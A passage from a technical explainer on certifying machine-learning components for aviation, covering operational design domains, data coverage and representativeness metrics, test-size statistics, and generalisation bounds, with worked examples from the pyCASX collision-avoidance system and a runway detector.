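The average miss rate over all approaches is 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.06 × 0.08% + 0.04 × 0.90%, or about 0.077%, which is within the limit. A reviewer who saw only this average would pass the detector, although in the worst weather it misses the runway nine times as often as the requirement allows. The developers therefore have to set the ODD's lower limit at 3.5 km. An ODD may be stricter than the OD, but the developers also need a plan for the 4% of approaches that would then have no working detector.

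The first remedy is to improve the model. This preserves the full operation, but the necessary data are scarce. If 4% of approaches take place in the lowest band, developers need about 25,000 approaches to record 1,000 in that band. Simulated haze is easier to obtain, but the developers then have to show that it resembles real haze. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour in all conditions, so they must repeat the tests in good weather too. If the camera did not capture the runway edge, training cannot recover it, and the system needs a different sensor.

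The developers could instead narrow the system's OD to visibility of at least 3.5 km. This needs the least engineering, but an airline with 50,000 approaches a year would lose the system on about 2,000 of them, often when crews would most like the help. The manufacturer would also have to revise the description of how crews use the system. Visibility can still fall below 3.5 km after an approach has begun, so some response to leaving the OD would still be necessary.

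The third option is a fallback, such as radio guidance from the ground or a handover to the pilot, which takes over when visibility is between 2 and 3.5 km. The system keeps its OD, but the manufacturer has to develop, test and maintain a second way of doing the job, and the switch between the two can fail. A monitor must also trigger the switch at the right time. If the visibility measurement can be up to 20% too high, a true 3.5 km may be measured as 4.2 km, so the monitor has to switch at a reading of 4.2 km and will sometimes reject conditions that the detector could handle. The same margin applies if crews use that measurement to stay within a narrower OD.

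The fallback is probably the best choice where airports already have radio guidance and crews train with it. Elsewhere, it would make sense to release the system with a narrower OD and widen that domain once the model has improved. The system's engineers and its operator should make either decision, because the model's developers bear few of the costs.

### The pyCASX collision-avoidance system

The fullest published example of this tracing is for pyCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and advises them how to avoid it. The established systems it imitates look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. PyCASX compresses the tables with neural networks, using one ML component for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones.

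Werner and colleagues first described the intended use, wrote an OD and divided the system into functions. Only the functions that work out the advice use machine learning. Conventional equipment finds the aircraft's own position by GPS, receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and displays the result. The researchers then went through the OD and decided what each entry meant for each component. These are some of their decisions for the vertical component:

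| Entry in the system's OD | Entry in the component's ODD | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 ft either way | The advice depends on the difference between the aircraft |
| Climb or descent of up to 5,000 ft per minute | The same | The component uses it directly |
| Own aircraft able to climb or descend at 2,000 ft per minute or more | The same | The aircraft must be able to follow the advice |
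| No terrain or structures | None | Another system warns of these |
| Pilot or remote pilot | Reaction time of 0 seconds | An assumption from earlier research |
| GPS positioning | No GPS error | An assumption, because GPS is usually accurate |

A reviewer can check some of the ranges with simple arithmetic. The ODD covers the last 60 seconds before the aircraft come too close. If one climbs and the other descends at 5,000 ft per minute, their altitudes change relative to each other by 10,000 ft in that time, which matches the limit in the table. Horizontally, two aircraft flying head-on, each at the maximum 600 knots, would close 20 nautical miles in a minute. That is about 121,500 ft, close to the ODD's limit of 122,000 ft. Twenty nautical miles is also the minimum radio range in the OD, so the fastest head-on intruder might come into range just as the 60 seconds begin. Werner and colleagues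 do not comment on this lack of margin, which a reviewer can find by tracing but not by reading any single row on its own.

The last two rows of the table would fail a strict review. No pilot reacts instantly, so every real encounter lies outside the written ODD. At a closing rate of 10,000 ft per minute, a five-second delay reduces vertical separation by about 830 ft. The assumption of no GPS error also excludes solar storms and jamming, though the researchers mention only solar storms. Both assumptions are acceptable in a research demonstration, but in a product the developers would have to pass them to the safety assessment, then either build realistic delays and errors into the data or show that another part of the system compensates for them.

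Werner and colleagues judged that they fully met 72.2% of the EASA requirements they considered and partly met the rest. Their printed list marks eight of eleven as complete, about the same share, but it omits Objectives DA-02 and DA-07 to DA-09. The framework calls for an independent expert review of the ODD, but the case study doesn't report one. The case study is therefore good evidence that engineers can trace an ODD to its system, but it provides little evidence about whether the validation would work.

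Werner and colleagues also compare their ODD for the horizontal component with one from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning in aviation. MLEAP's version has only six parameters. They rightly criticize it for not limiting the type of aircraft, which means its data could include helicopters, and for omitting how quickly the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. They also fault it for lacking data distributions, but their own tables give distributions only for parameters with a single fixed value. They intend to fill in the others after collecting the data, which risks the same circularity as learning the ODD's boundary from training data.

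The two ODDs also differ in their ranges. MLEAP's starts 101 seconds before the loss of separation and the DLR's 60 seconds before, and Werner and colleagues do not explain the difference. They acknowledge that their table cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, such as a speed limit that varies with the flight rules. The table can hold only the widest range that any of the rules allows, so a reviewer has to look for the dependencies elsewhere.

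### Does a human-readable domain describe the model's world?

All this checking assumes that the parameters people choose are the ones that matter to the model. Philippa Ryan and John McDermid dispute this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York. A network learns from arrays of numbers, so the boundary of what it can handle need not follow the categories people use, such as roads, fog and pedestrians. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a detector that labelled a piece of street art as a bus, which nobody would have predicted from a sensible list of weather and road types. They think tightening the ODD and adding edge cases will close a few gaps at considerable cost, and may create false confidence.

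Ryan and McDermid propose starting with a human-written domain, training the model, and then "interrogating" it to discover where it actually works. Safety engineers would use the result to design monitors and other protections, and would retrain the model only if a gap were serious and they had no better way to manage it. The region this process is meant to find is essentially the model scope.

Work on scientific modelling supports their diagnosis. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) observes that when a model is built on a few measurable features, modellers can use those features to specify where it applies and withhold predictions elsewhere. This is harder for deep neural networks, but even an imperfect domain is better than none. Without one, the paper notes, testers would have to try the network on every possible phenomenon, however remote from its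 training.

Another reply comes from PyCASX. Its networks take a few physical quantities that engineers can name, and the original tables supply correct advice for comparison, so the gap between human and numerical descriptions is small. More importantly, the human-readable ODD exposed the assumption that pilots react in zero seconds, which studying the networks would not have done because reaction time is not one of their inputs. Some dangerous assumptions, like this one, are about the world around a model and can't be found by studying the model alone.

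The objection is much stronger for cameras. Image parameters such as contrast and blur partly address it, but people still choose them, and a monitor can miss novel conditions. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's output stays within a plausible range. This catches some of the resulting errors, but a bounding box around the wrong strip of tarmac could still pass.

A more direct approach is to search for weaknesses that can be described in terms people understand. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to label test images with attributes from an ODD, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the pedestrian is hidden. An algorithm then looks for combinations of attributes on which the model under test performs badly. The paper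 reports systematic weaknesses in several publicly available vision models.

Automatic labels contain mistakes, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of partly hidden pedestrians and 5% of the others. If only 60% of the "hidden" labels are right, the error rate among images with that label is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If 90% of the "not hidden" labels are right, the rate among those images is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues recover the true rate with a formula that, in its simplest form, is

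*e* = (*a* × *q* − *b* × (1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1),

where *a* and *b* are the observed error rates for the two labels, and *p* and *q* are the shares of each label that are right. Here *e* = (0.20 × 0.9 − 0.075 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.30, as it should.

The simple formula works only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes. The researchers' experiments show that they are sometimes related, which is unsurprising because a dark, distant figure is difficult for both the labelling model and the detector. The full formula has correction terms, but estimating them takes extensive human work. The method also searches only the dimensions that experts supply, so it can show that a detector is weak on hidden pedestrians but will not check street art unless somebody thinks to include it.

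*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also uses models trained on images and text to find a classifier's systematic errors, and examines how well this works on military images. Such images are rare in the models' training data, so the models may represent them inaccurately. Runways seen from a cockpit could present the same difficulty. If so, engineers using such a model to examine the runway detector would miss errors involving features that the model represents poorly.

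Ryan and McDermid are right that agreement between an ODD and the system's requirements does not show that a model works throughout the ODD. But interrogating the model also depends on the human-written ODD, which provides a starting point and the terms for reporting the findings. If developers discover that a detector fails on wet concrete, they can add a limit on wet runways as a derived requirement and send it to the safety assessment under Objectives DA-08 and DA-09. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible a full interrogation would be. They also note that retraining can move the model's real boundary, in which case the safety engineers must revise their work too.

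## Measuring how much of the ODD the data and tests cover

With the ODD's limits settled, engineers have to show that their data and tests reach all of it. A data set is complete if no region of the ODD is empty, and representative if each region's share of the data matches its share of real operation. Suppose the runway detector's developers divide its ODD by distance and by the height of the sun, and compare three invented sets of 1,000 images:

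| Region | Share of real approaches | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, far from the runway | 60% | 250 | 630 | 600 |
| High sun, near the runway | 30% | 250 | 315 | 300 |
| Low sun, far from the runway | 7% | 250 | 55 | 70 |
| Low sun, near the runway | 3% | 250 | 0 | 30 |

Set A is complete but unrepresentative, so a simple average over its images would give low sun too much weight. Set B is nearly representative but contains no evidence about the last part of a landing in low sun. Set C is both complete and representative. Achieving both is easy with four regions but very hard with millions.

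### EASA's suggested methods

Under Objective DM-07, EASA expects applicants to verify their data throughout data management, including the completeness and representativeness of the training, validation and test sets. For completeness, it suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals. Each combination of intervals forms a box, or "hypercube" if there are more than three parameters, which this section calls a cell. The applicant has to decide how fine the intervals should be, then counts the data points in each cell.

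EASA also suggests using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, then plotting every point along two or three of them. Clusters or empty areas in the plot may indicate incomplete data. But a representative data set will have clusters wherever aircraft usually fly, so thinning them out can make it less representative. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a gap, just as a hollow ball of points looks like a solid disc from any side.

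For representativeness, EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the distribution of a parameter in the data with the distribution it should have. These tests suit quantities such as altitude, time of day and image brightness, but EASA warns that such quantities may be too shallow for images. One alternative is a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers don't need to label the images, but they do need examples of both suitable and unsuitable data sets.

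EASA wants applicants to set requirements for these techniques before choosing them, so that nobody picks a test because the data pass it. It also expects extensive expert judgement, because the MLEAP research project concluded that completeness needs a case-by-case assessment with several methods.

EASA's Objective DM-08 is a final check that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. The applicant verifies that it identified the input space correctly, reassesses the ODD, confirms that all three data sets meet their requirements, and shows that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not specify that level. The check can start early, but the applicant can finish it only after verifying the model on its target hardware. If testing has revealed a missing parameter by then, the applicant has to add it to the ODD and measure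 the coverage again.

### Counting cells for VerticalCAS

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a step-by-step method for counting cells. Engineers combine related parameters where they can, work out how the rest depend on each other, remove impossible or harmless combinations, divide each parameter into bins, and count the cells that contain data. The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, the vertical component of the pyCASX collision-avoidance system.

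VerticalCAS has five variables, too few to need combining. The altitude difference between the two aircraft ranges from −1,500 to 1,500 ft, in 100 bins of 30 ft. Each aircraft's vertical rate ranges from −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute, in 32 bins. The time to closest approach ranges from 0 to 60 seconds, in one-second bins. The fifth variable, the system's previous advice, has nine possible values. The table shows how the number of cells falls. The second and fourth totals follow from the bin counts, and the others come from the paper.

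| Step | Cells left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9) | 55,296,000 | Choice of bin sizes |
| Treat the previous advice as one value | 6,144,000 | Choice of what to check |
| Treat the intruder's vertical rate as one value | 192,000 | The intruder flew level in the simulations |
| Remove aircraft that are moving apart vertically | 96,000 | Geometry, if both aircraft keep their vertical rates |
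| Remove altitude differences too large to close in time | 76,416 | Physics, if the intruder flies level |

The last step uses an altitude bound. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical separation below 100 ft at the closest approach as a conflict. With the intruder flying level, only the aircraft carrying VerticalCAS can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53.3 ft per second. If *τ* is the number of seconds left, the largest altitude difference that could still lead to a conflict is

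*h*ₘₐₓ(*τ*) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × *τ*) ft.

With ten seconds left, for example, the bound is about 633 ft, so a cell at 900 ft is excluded. The bound reaches the full 1,500 ft when 53.3 × *τ* = 1,400, or *τ* ≈ 26 seconds. With more time than that, every altitude difference in the ODD could lead to a conflict.

The coverage is then

*r* = (remaining cells that contain at least one data point) / (all remaining cells),

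and Stefani and colleagues require *r* = 1. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%).

### Why so much data covers so little

The data set is large enough in principle to cover every cell. Hitting all 76,416 cells would take about 900,000 picks on average if the picks were independent and every cell were equally likely. But the rows are successive readings from simulated flights, so each is usually close to the one before, and the flights resemble each other.

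The same group's later paper describes these flights in more detail. The simulations were not designed to cover the ODD. They began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft followed the system's advice at about 30 seconds. Its vertical rate then depended on which of a few manoeuvres the system had advised, such as a climb or a strong climb. Most altitude differences were within 500 ft, and many readings were outside the ODD because they came after the closest approach.

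Removing cells lowered the coverage because 4,454 of the 6,455 occupied cells were among those removed. The method removes cells in which the aircraft are moving apart. Most of the occupied cells were of this kind, probably because aircraft move apart after they follow the system's advice.

The list of 74,415 empty cells is probably the most useful result, more so than the percentage. Engineers can convert each cell into an altitude difference, a vertical rate and a time, simulate that encounter, and then count the empty cells again.

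### Which reductions rest on physics

Most of the reduction comes from decisions about what to test. Fixing the previous advice and the intruder's vertical rate divides the number of cells by 288, whereas the two rules based on aircraft movement divide it by only about 2.5.

Holding the intruder's vertical rate at zero matters most. The ODD in the study allows an intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft per minute, but the coverage figure includes only level intruders. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, they can close the gap twice as fast, and the altitude bound reaches the full range at about 13 seconds instead of 26. Restoring the 32 intruder rates and applying the same rules would leave roughly 2.8 million cells, and the existing data would cover well under 1% of them. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, for which a level intruder is a reasonable simplification.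 For a real approval, the developers would have to restrict the ODD to level intruders or also test climbing and descending ones.

They leave out the previous advice because it keeps the system's advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But the new advice can depend on the old, so tests that leave out this variable can't show whether the system wrongly switches from "climb" to "descend" halfway through an encounter.

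The altitude bound is the best-founded reduction, given a level intruder and the limit on vertical rate. The rule that removes cells where the aircraft are moving apart is weaker, although Stefani and colleagues state that their method discards no safety-relevant combination. Suppose an aircraft is 50 ft below a level intruder and descending at 150 ft per minute, 15 seconds before the closest approach. It will pass 87.5 ft below the intruder, which is a conflict under their 100 ft threshold, yet the rule removes this case. The rule also assumes that the aircraft keeps moving away, whereas the altitude bound allows it to change its vertical rate. A safer rule would remove a cell only if the aircraft could not come within 100 ft of each other even after changing their vertical rates.

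### Checking the proportions

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, used data from the same earlier simulations to test representativeness, which requires a target distribution for every parameter. They recommend taking the distribution from real operation if possible, otherwise from reference simulations, then from physical or statistical assumptions, and last from expert knowledge or existing standards. In their demonstration, they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions to choose an even spread for the time to the closest approach and a bell curve for both the altitude difference and the aircraft's own vertical rate.

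They first tried the chi-squared test, one of the goodness-of-fit tests that EASA names. It adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all the bins, where *O* is the observed number of points in a bin and *E* the expected number. But this sum grows with the size of the data set. Suppose half the points should fall in each of two bins, but 50.1% fall in one of them. With 2,000 points the sum is 0.008, and the data pass easily. With two million points it is 8, above the usual limit of 3.84, so the data fail because of a difference of no practical importance. In the study, even the time to the closest approach failed, although it was spread almost perfectly evenly.

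Stefani and colleagues therefore replaced the test with two measures of how large a difference is. Cramér's V is √(χ²/*n*), where χ² is the chi-squared sum and *n* the number of points, which gives 0.002 for the two-million-point example. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

*D* = Σ *P* × log(*P*/*Q*),

where *P* is the target share of a bin and *Q* its share of the data. It is most sensitive to bins that should contain data but have very little. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers gave such bins a share of one in a million.

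The two measures gave opposite ratings for altitude difference, so the choice of measure matters. The data fell in about 90% of the bins but clustered near zero. The divergence was 1.04, which the researchers rate as a fail, while Cramér's V was 0.17, which they rate as good. They accept a parameter only if every bin contains data and both measures are satisfactory, so altitude difference fails. But they assumed a very broad bell curve, and they acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. The poor divergence score may therefore reflect an unrealistic assumed distribution more than poor data. The researchers set the thresholds for "good" and "fail" themselves as guidance, since EASA sets none.

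Checking one parameter at a time can hide large gaps. The data covered all the time bins, about 90% of the altitude bins and 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate. If the three varied independently, the data could fill roughly 58% of the combinations. In the cell count, the data filled about 3%, though that count used somewhat different ranges and bins.

The true proportions are often unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by combining limited observations with prior beliefs, and reports a range instead of a single score. One of its measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. In the runway example, the distance from real operation is 0.40 for set A and 0.045 for set B. Set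 B scores well despite its empty region, so a good representativeness score can't replace a check for completeness.

The worked example divides driving conditions into 32 categories and uses 1,600 invented scenarios, which deliberately over-represent bad weather, night and other difficult conditions. Even so, the distance between the scenarios and the observations of real driving is only 0.001 to 0.005. The example appears to use the scenarios' own counts as those observations, which would make close agreement almost inevitable. It illustrates the calculation, but a real assessment would need separate observations from the road.

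### Other ways to deal with the growth in combinations

Dividing each parameter into ten bins gives 100,000 cells for five parameters and ten billion for ten. Physical rules can eliminate most of these cells in only a few ODDs, so researchers have tried other approaches.

Clustering groups similar scenarios so that engineers can test a few from each group. *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a sampling method of this kind, which assumes that the distributions of the scenario parameters are available. The method reduces the number of tests, but Stefani and colleagues object that it does not account for interactions between parameters. If so, a dangerous combination could go unnoticed in a group of mostly harmless scenarios.

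Vine copulas describe how a set of parameters varies together by combining the relationships between pairs. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses them to estimate the probability of airline accidents, which can be one in 100 million or lower. Vine copulas can show that a combination of parameter values is very unlikely, but they do not remove any cells, and the number of pairs grows from 10 with five parameters to 190 with twenty. They help reduce the work only if the authority allows the applicant to skip unlikely combinations.

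Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump at each data point and adds the bumps together, so regions with little data appear as low areas. Stefani and colleagues describe it as more scalable than drawing a boundary around the data or a sphere around each point. A boundary ignores gaps inside it, and spheres can give coverage above 100%. Kernel density estimation helps engineers decide where to collect more data, but it gives no natural point at which to stop collecting, and the width of the bumps affects which gaps are visible.

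Micro-ODDs are parts of an ODD small enough to test thoroughly. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, use them for a simulated shunting locomotive at a rail yard in Munich. They fix the route, the task and the weather (clear and sunny, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.), and split the route into four sections wherever the track layout changes. They also use plain cubes between 0.5 m and 3 m wide in place of the many possible obstacles. This suits their locomotive, which only has to detect whether something is in its path, not identify it.

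The 56 test runs combined eight situations with seven obstacle sizes, including no obstacle, and exposed several faults. Detection became unreliable for 2 m cubes and failed for larger ones, up to about the size of a freight wagon. The locomotive also stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track because its digital map was too coarse. With no obstacle ahead, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

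Finding these faults in so few runs is a good result, but many combinations remain untested. Repeating the 56 runs for every combination of five kinds of weather, four times of day and twenty tracks would take 22,400 runs. The cubes also leave out thin or low obstacles and those that reflect little of the laser sensor's light. Micro-ODDs are therefore most useful for a staged release, in which the locomotive may operate only in the micro-ODDs that engineers have already tested.

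### Must every cell contain a test?

Stefani and colleagues require data in every remaining cell, however unlikely. The main argument for this is that rare combinations can be the most dangerous, and sampling in proportion to real operation can miss them. If a combination occurs once in a million readings, two million independent readings still have about a 14% chance of missing it. Frequency estimates are also least reliable where data are scarce, so a rule that excludes "unlikely" cells may exclude the wrong ones.

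Hans-Werner Wiesbrock argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that tests must also follow the proportions of real operation. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both sets cover both categories, but neither result matches the classifier's accuracy in use, which is 90.7% at Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs.

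If every cell counts equally, engineers may spend most of their effort on conditions that hardly ever occur. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and would let applicants drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees.

The two positions can be reconciled. Equal coverage is good for finding gaps, and realistic proportions are necessary for estimating how often the system will fail. Engineers can put tests in every cell, add more where failures would be severe, and then weight the results by how often each cell occurs. Both of Wiesbrock's testers could have reached 90.7% this way. A wrong weight would distort the average, but engineers could still see which regions were untested.

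EASA's wording can be read as requiring less than full coverage. EASA anticipates that completing the verification of the trained model (Objective LM-16) and of the ML component (IMP-12) will involve evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This could mean that every pair of bins from two different parameters must appear in at least one test. The original VerticalCAS bins form only 19,280 such pairs, compared with more than 55 million full combinations, and a single test covers ten pairs.

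Covering pairs of conditions may not be enough for collision avoidance, where the danger often depends on three conditions at once. A test set could include a small altitude difference with little time left, a small altitude difference with fast closure, and fast closure with little time left, but never all three together. Stefani and colleagues define completeness in terms of pairs in their representativeness paper, but their VerticalCAS count uses full combinations. An applicant should agree with the authority on which interpretation to use before collecting data.

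### One test in a cell

Even 100% coverage would not show that VerticalCAS gives good advice. The formula counts a cell as covered if it contains one data point, even if the advice at that point was wrong. Stefani and colleagues compare this with a long-established model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting a test in a cell meets only the first condition.

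A network that is correct at one point in a cell may be wrong elsewhere in it. The correct advice could change from "climb" to "maintain level flight" partway across the cell, and the network could switch in the wrong place. Similar inputs can also produce quite different signals inside a network. Wiesbrock suggests dividing cells until the chance of failure is about the same everywhere within each one, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. Halving the bins for altitude, vertical rate and time would also multiply the 76,416 cells by eight. The same data would then cover a smaller percentage of them, so a coverage figure means little without the bin sizes.

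Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that one appearance of a faulty input combination can be enough to expose a fault in conventional software, but one appearance in the training data may be too few to influence a model. In their pilot study, uneven data sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Developers therefore need to count the training examples in each cell and separately measure error rates within cells.

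## Testing that the model performs as required across the ODD

Once the test data cover the whole ODD, engineers can measure how often the model fails there. EASA calls for this evaluation under Objective LM-09 and expects the applicant to pass the results to the safety assessment. Before testing, engineers must decide what counts as one test and what counts as a failure. For the runway detector, they could test single images and count a failure when a box edge is more than three pixels off, or test whole approaches and count a failure when the detector loses the runway for more than two seconds. The second definition is closer to what endangers an aircraft, but it makes each test far more expensive.

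### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A limit of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 tests, and every failure raises that number:

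| Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 1,696,000 |

These limits hold only if the engineers fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing until the running total looks good, they will pass too many bad models.

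Even a good model can fail a test of the minimum size. Suppose the runway detector may miss the runway in at most 0.10% of images, and its true miss rate is 0.04%. The minimum test of 3,000 images allows no misses, so the detector has only a 30% chance of passing. A test of 20,000 images allows up to 12 misses, which raises that chance to about 94%. Developers should therefore plan for several times the minimum number of images.

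### Assumptions that fail in practice

The assumption that tests are independent is usually the first to fail. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that works on one will probably work on the next. If 300,000 images come from 1,000 approaches, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, which would support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate. Approaches to the same runway also share its markings and surroundings. If the images show 30 runways and the detector works on all of them, the engineers can claim only that it would fail on fewer than about 10% of new runways.

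The tests must also resemble real operation, and synthetic images often fall short of this. EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope.

Repeated use also weakens a test set. Suppose ten models have failure rates at the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, allows developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but only under careful control. A simple control is to divide the 5% by the number of models. For ten models, this raises the minimum from 300,000 tests to about 530,000.

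Labelling errors matter more as failures become rarer. If 99.9% of the labels in a set of 300,000 images are right, 300 are wrong, but a model exactly at the limit of 1 failure in 100,000 images would fail on only about three. The engineers would have to check every apparent failure by hand, and a wrong label could still hide a real failure.

Finally, developers have to test the model that will run on the aircraft. They often compress a trained network or convert it for the aircraft's computer, so EASA expects them to run the test set again on the resulting model.

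### What an average hides

In the visibility example, an average hid a bad region, and a small region is even easier to miss. A cell with 1% of the tests and a 50% error rate adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. If that cell covers low sun, the errors will fall mainly on flights to a few airports at certain hours, and the crews on those flights will have a detector that is wrong half the time.

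A perfect score can mislead in the same way. If none of *n* tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate of a cell with a share *w* of those tests is about 3/(*w* × *n*). For a cell with 1% of 300,000 tests, this limit is 0.1%, a hundred times the overall limit. For a cell with 30 tests, it is about 10%.

Developers usually cannot run enough tests to prove a strict limit in every cell. The VerticalCAS coverage study ended with 76,416 cells, so 300,000 tests in each would total about 23 billion. A workable compromise is to group the cells into ten or twenty regions, within each of which the model should behave similarly, and set each region's limit according to how severe a failure there would be. Developers can then report the result for the worst region alongside the average. They should draw the regions before they see the results, because regions drawn afterwards can hide a cluster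 of failures by splitting it up.

### Generalisation bounds

Under Objective LM-04, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in operation. A bound is a value ε that exceeds this gap with probability greater than 1 − δ.

Some bounds depend on the model's complexity. EASA's example uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. If *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of training examples, then

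gap < √((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*).

With *d* = 100,000, *n* = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 2*n*/*d* is about 3, so the fraction is about 0.3 and the bound on the gap is about 0.55. A network with no training errors could therefore be wrong on up to 55% of new inputs, which is worse than guessing randomly between two classes. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion training examples.

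The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family, including models that merely memorise their training data, and for every distribution of inputs. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

A held-out test set avoids this problem because it measures one finished model. Under Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is now the number of independent tests. For a million tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12 percentage points, compared with 55 from the complexity formula. This margin does not depend on the network's size. For rare failures, the 3/*n* rule is even tighter. EASA suggests using bounds from the testing phase until complexity-based ones improve, and notes that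 the applicant then needs a large test set as well as a large training set.

This overlaps awkwardly with Objective LM-14, under which the applicant uses the test set to verify the anticipated bounds. If the bounds came from that same set, the check adds nothing. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper splits LM-04 into one objective for bounds established beforehand and another for bounds established afterwards, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). The split should make it clearer which kind of evidence an applicant is offering.

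Complexity-based bounds may not remain the only alternative to testing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) calculates how much a model's loss (its measure of error) could change if some of the training data were replaced with different examples. During training, the algorithm tracks a range for every weight that is wide enough to include the effect of any such replacement. If the ranges stay narrow, no small group of examples can have much influence on the model, which limits how far it can have memorised them. In experiments on small networks and on the final layers of larger image and language models, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other mathematically valid ones. Another method, based on approximations, repeatedly underestimated the true gap between loss on the training data and loss on new data, so it could not serve as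 a guarantee.

The new bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which is a problem for camera-based components. They also limit the gap averaged over all the training sets the developers might have drawn. But an authority has to approve one particular model, and a good test set is more direct evidence for that.

### Stability under small changes

A model can be right on one test image and wrong on an almost identical one. Under Objective LM-12, EASA therefore expects the applicant to verify that the trained model remains stable under disturbances such as sensor noise throughout the ODD. Engineers can vary each test input within the sensor's known error and record the largest change in the output. For the runway detector, they might add realistic camera noise and require every edge of the box to stay within one pixel of its original position.

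Collision avoidance needs a different criterion, because the correct advice has to change at some altitude difference. Near that point, an altitude error of 25 ft may legitimately change the advice. It would be more suspicious if the advice switched from "climb" to "descend" and back again as the altitude difference steadily increased.

Objective LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning whether training again with slightly different data or a different random start produces a similar model. Christensen and colleagues trained their collision-avoidance networks five times in each configuration. Beyond about 50 to 100 nodes per layer, extra nodes brought little improvement but much more variation between runs. A developer who trains a large network only once could therefore get an unusually good or bad model without realising it.

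### Formal verification of small networks

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a region. Many verification tools work on networks of ReLU nodes, each of which outputs either zero ("off") or its input unchanged ("on"). Once a tool has fixed which nodes are on, the network becomes a linear function, and the tool can calculate whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

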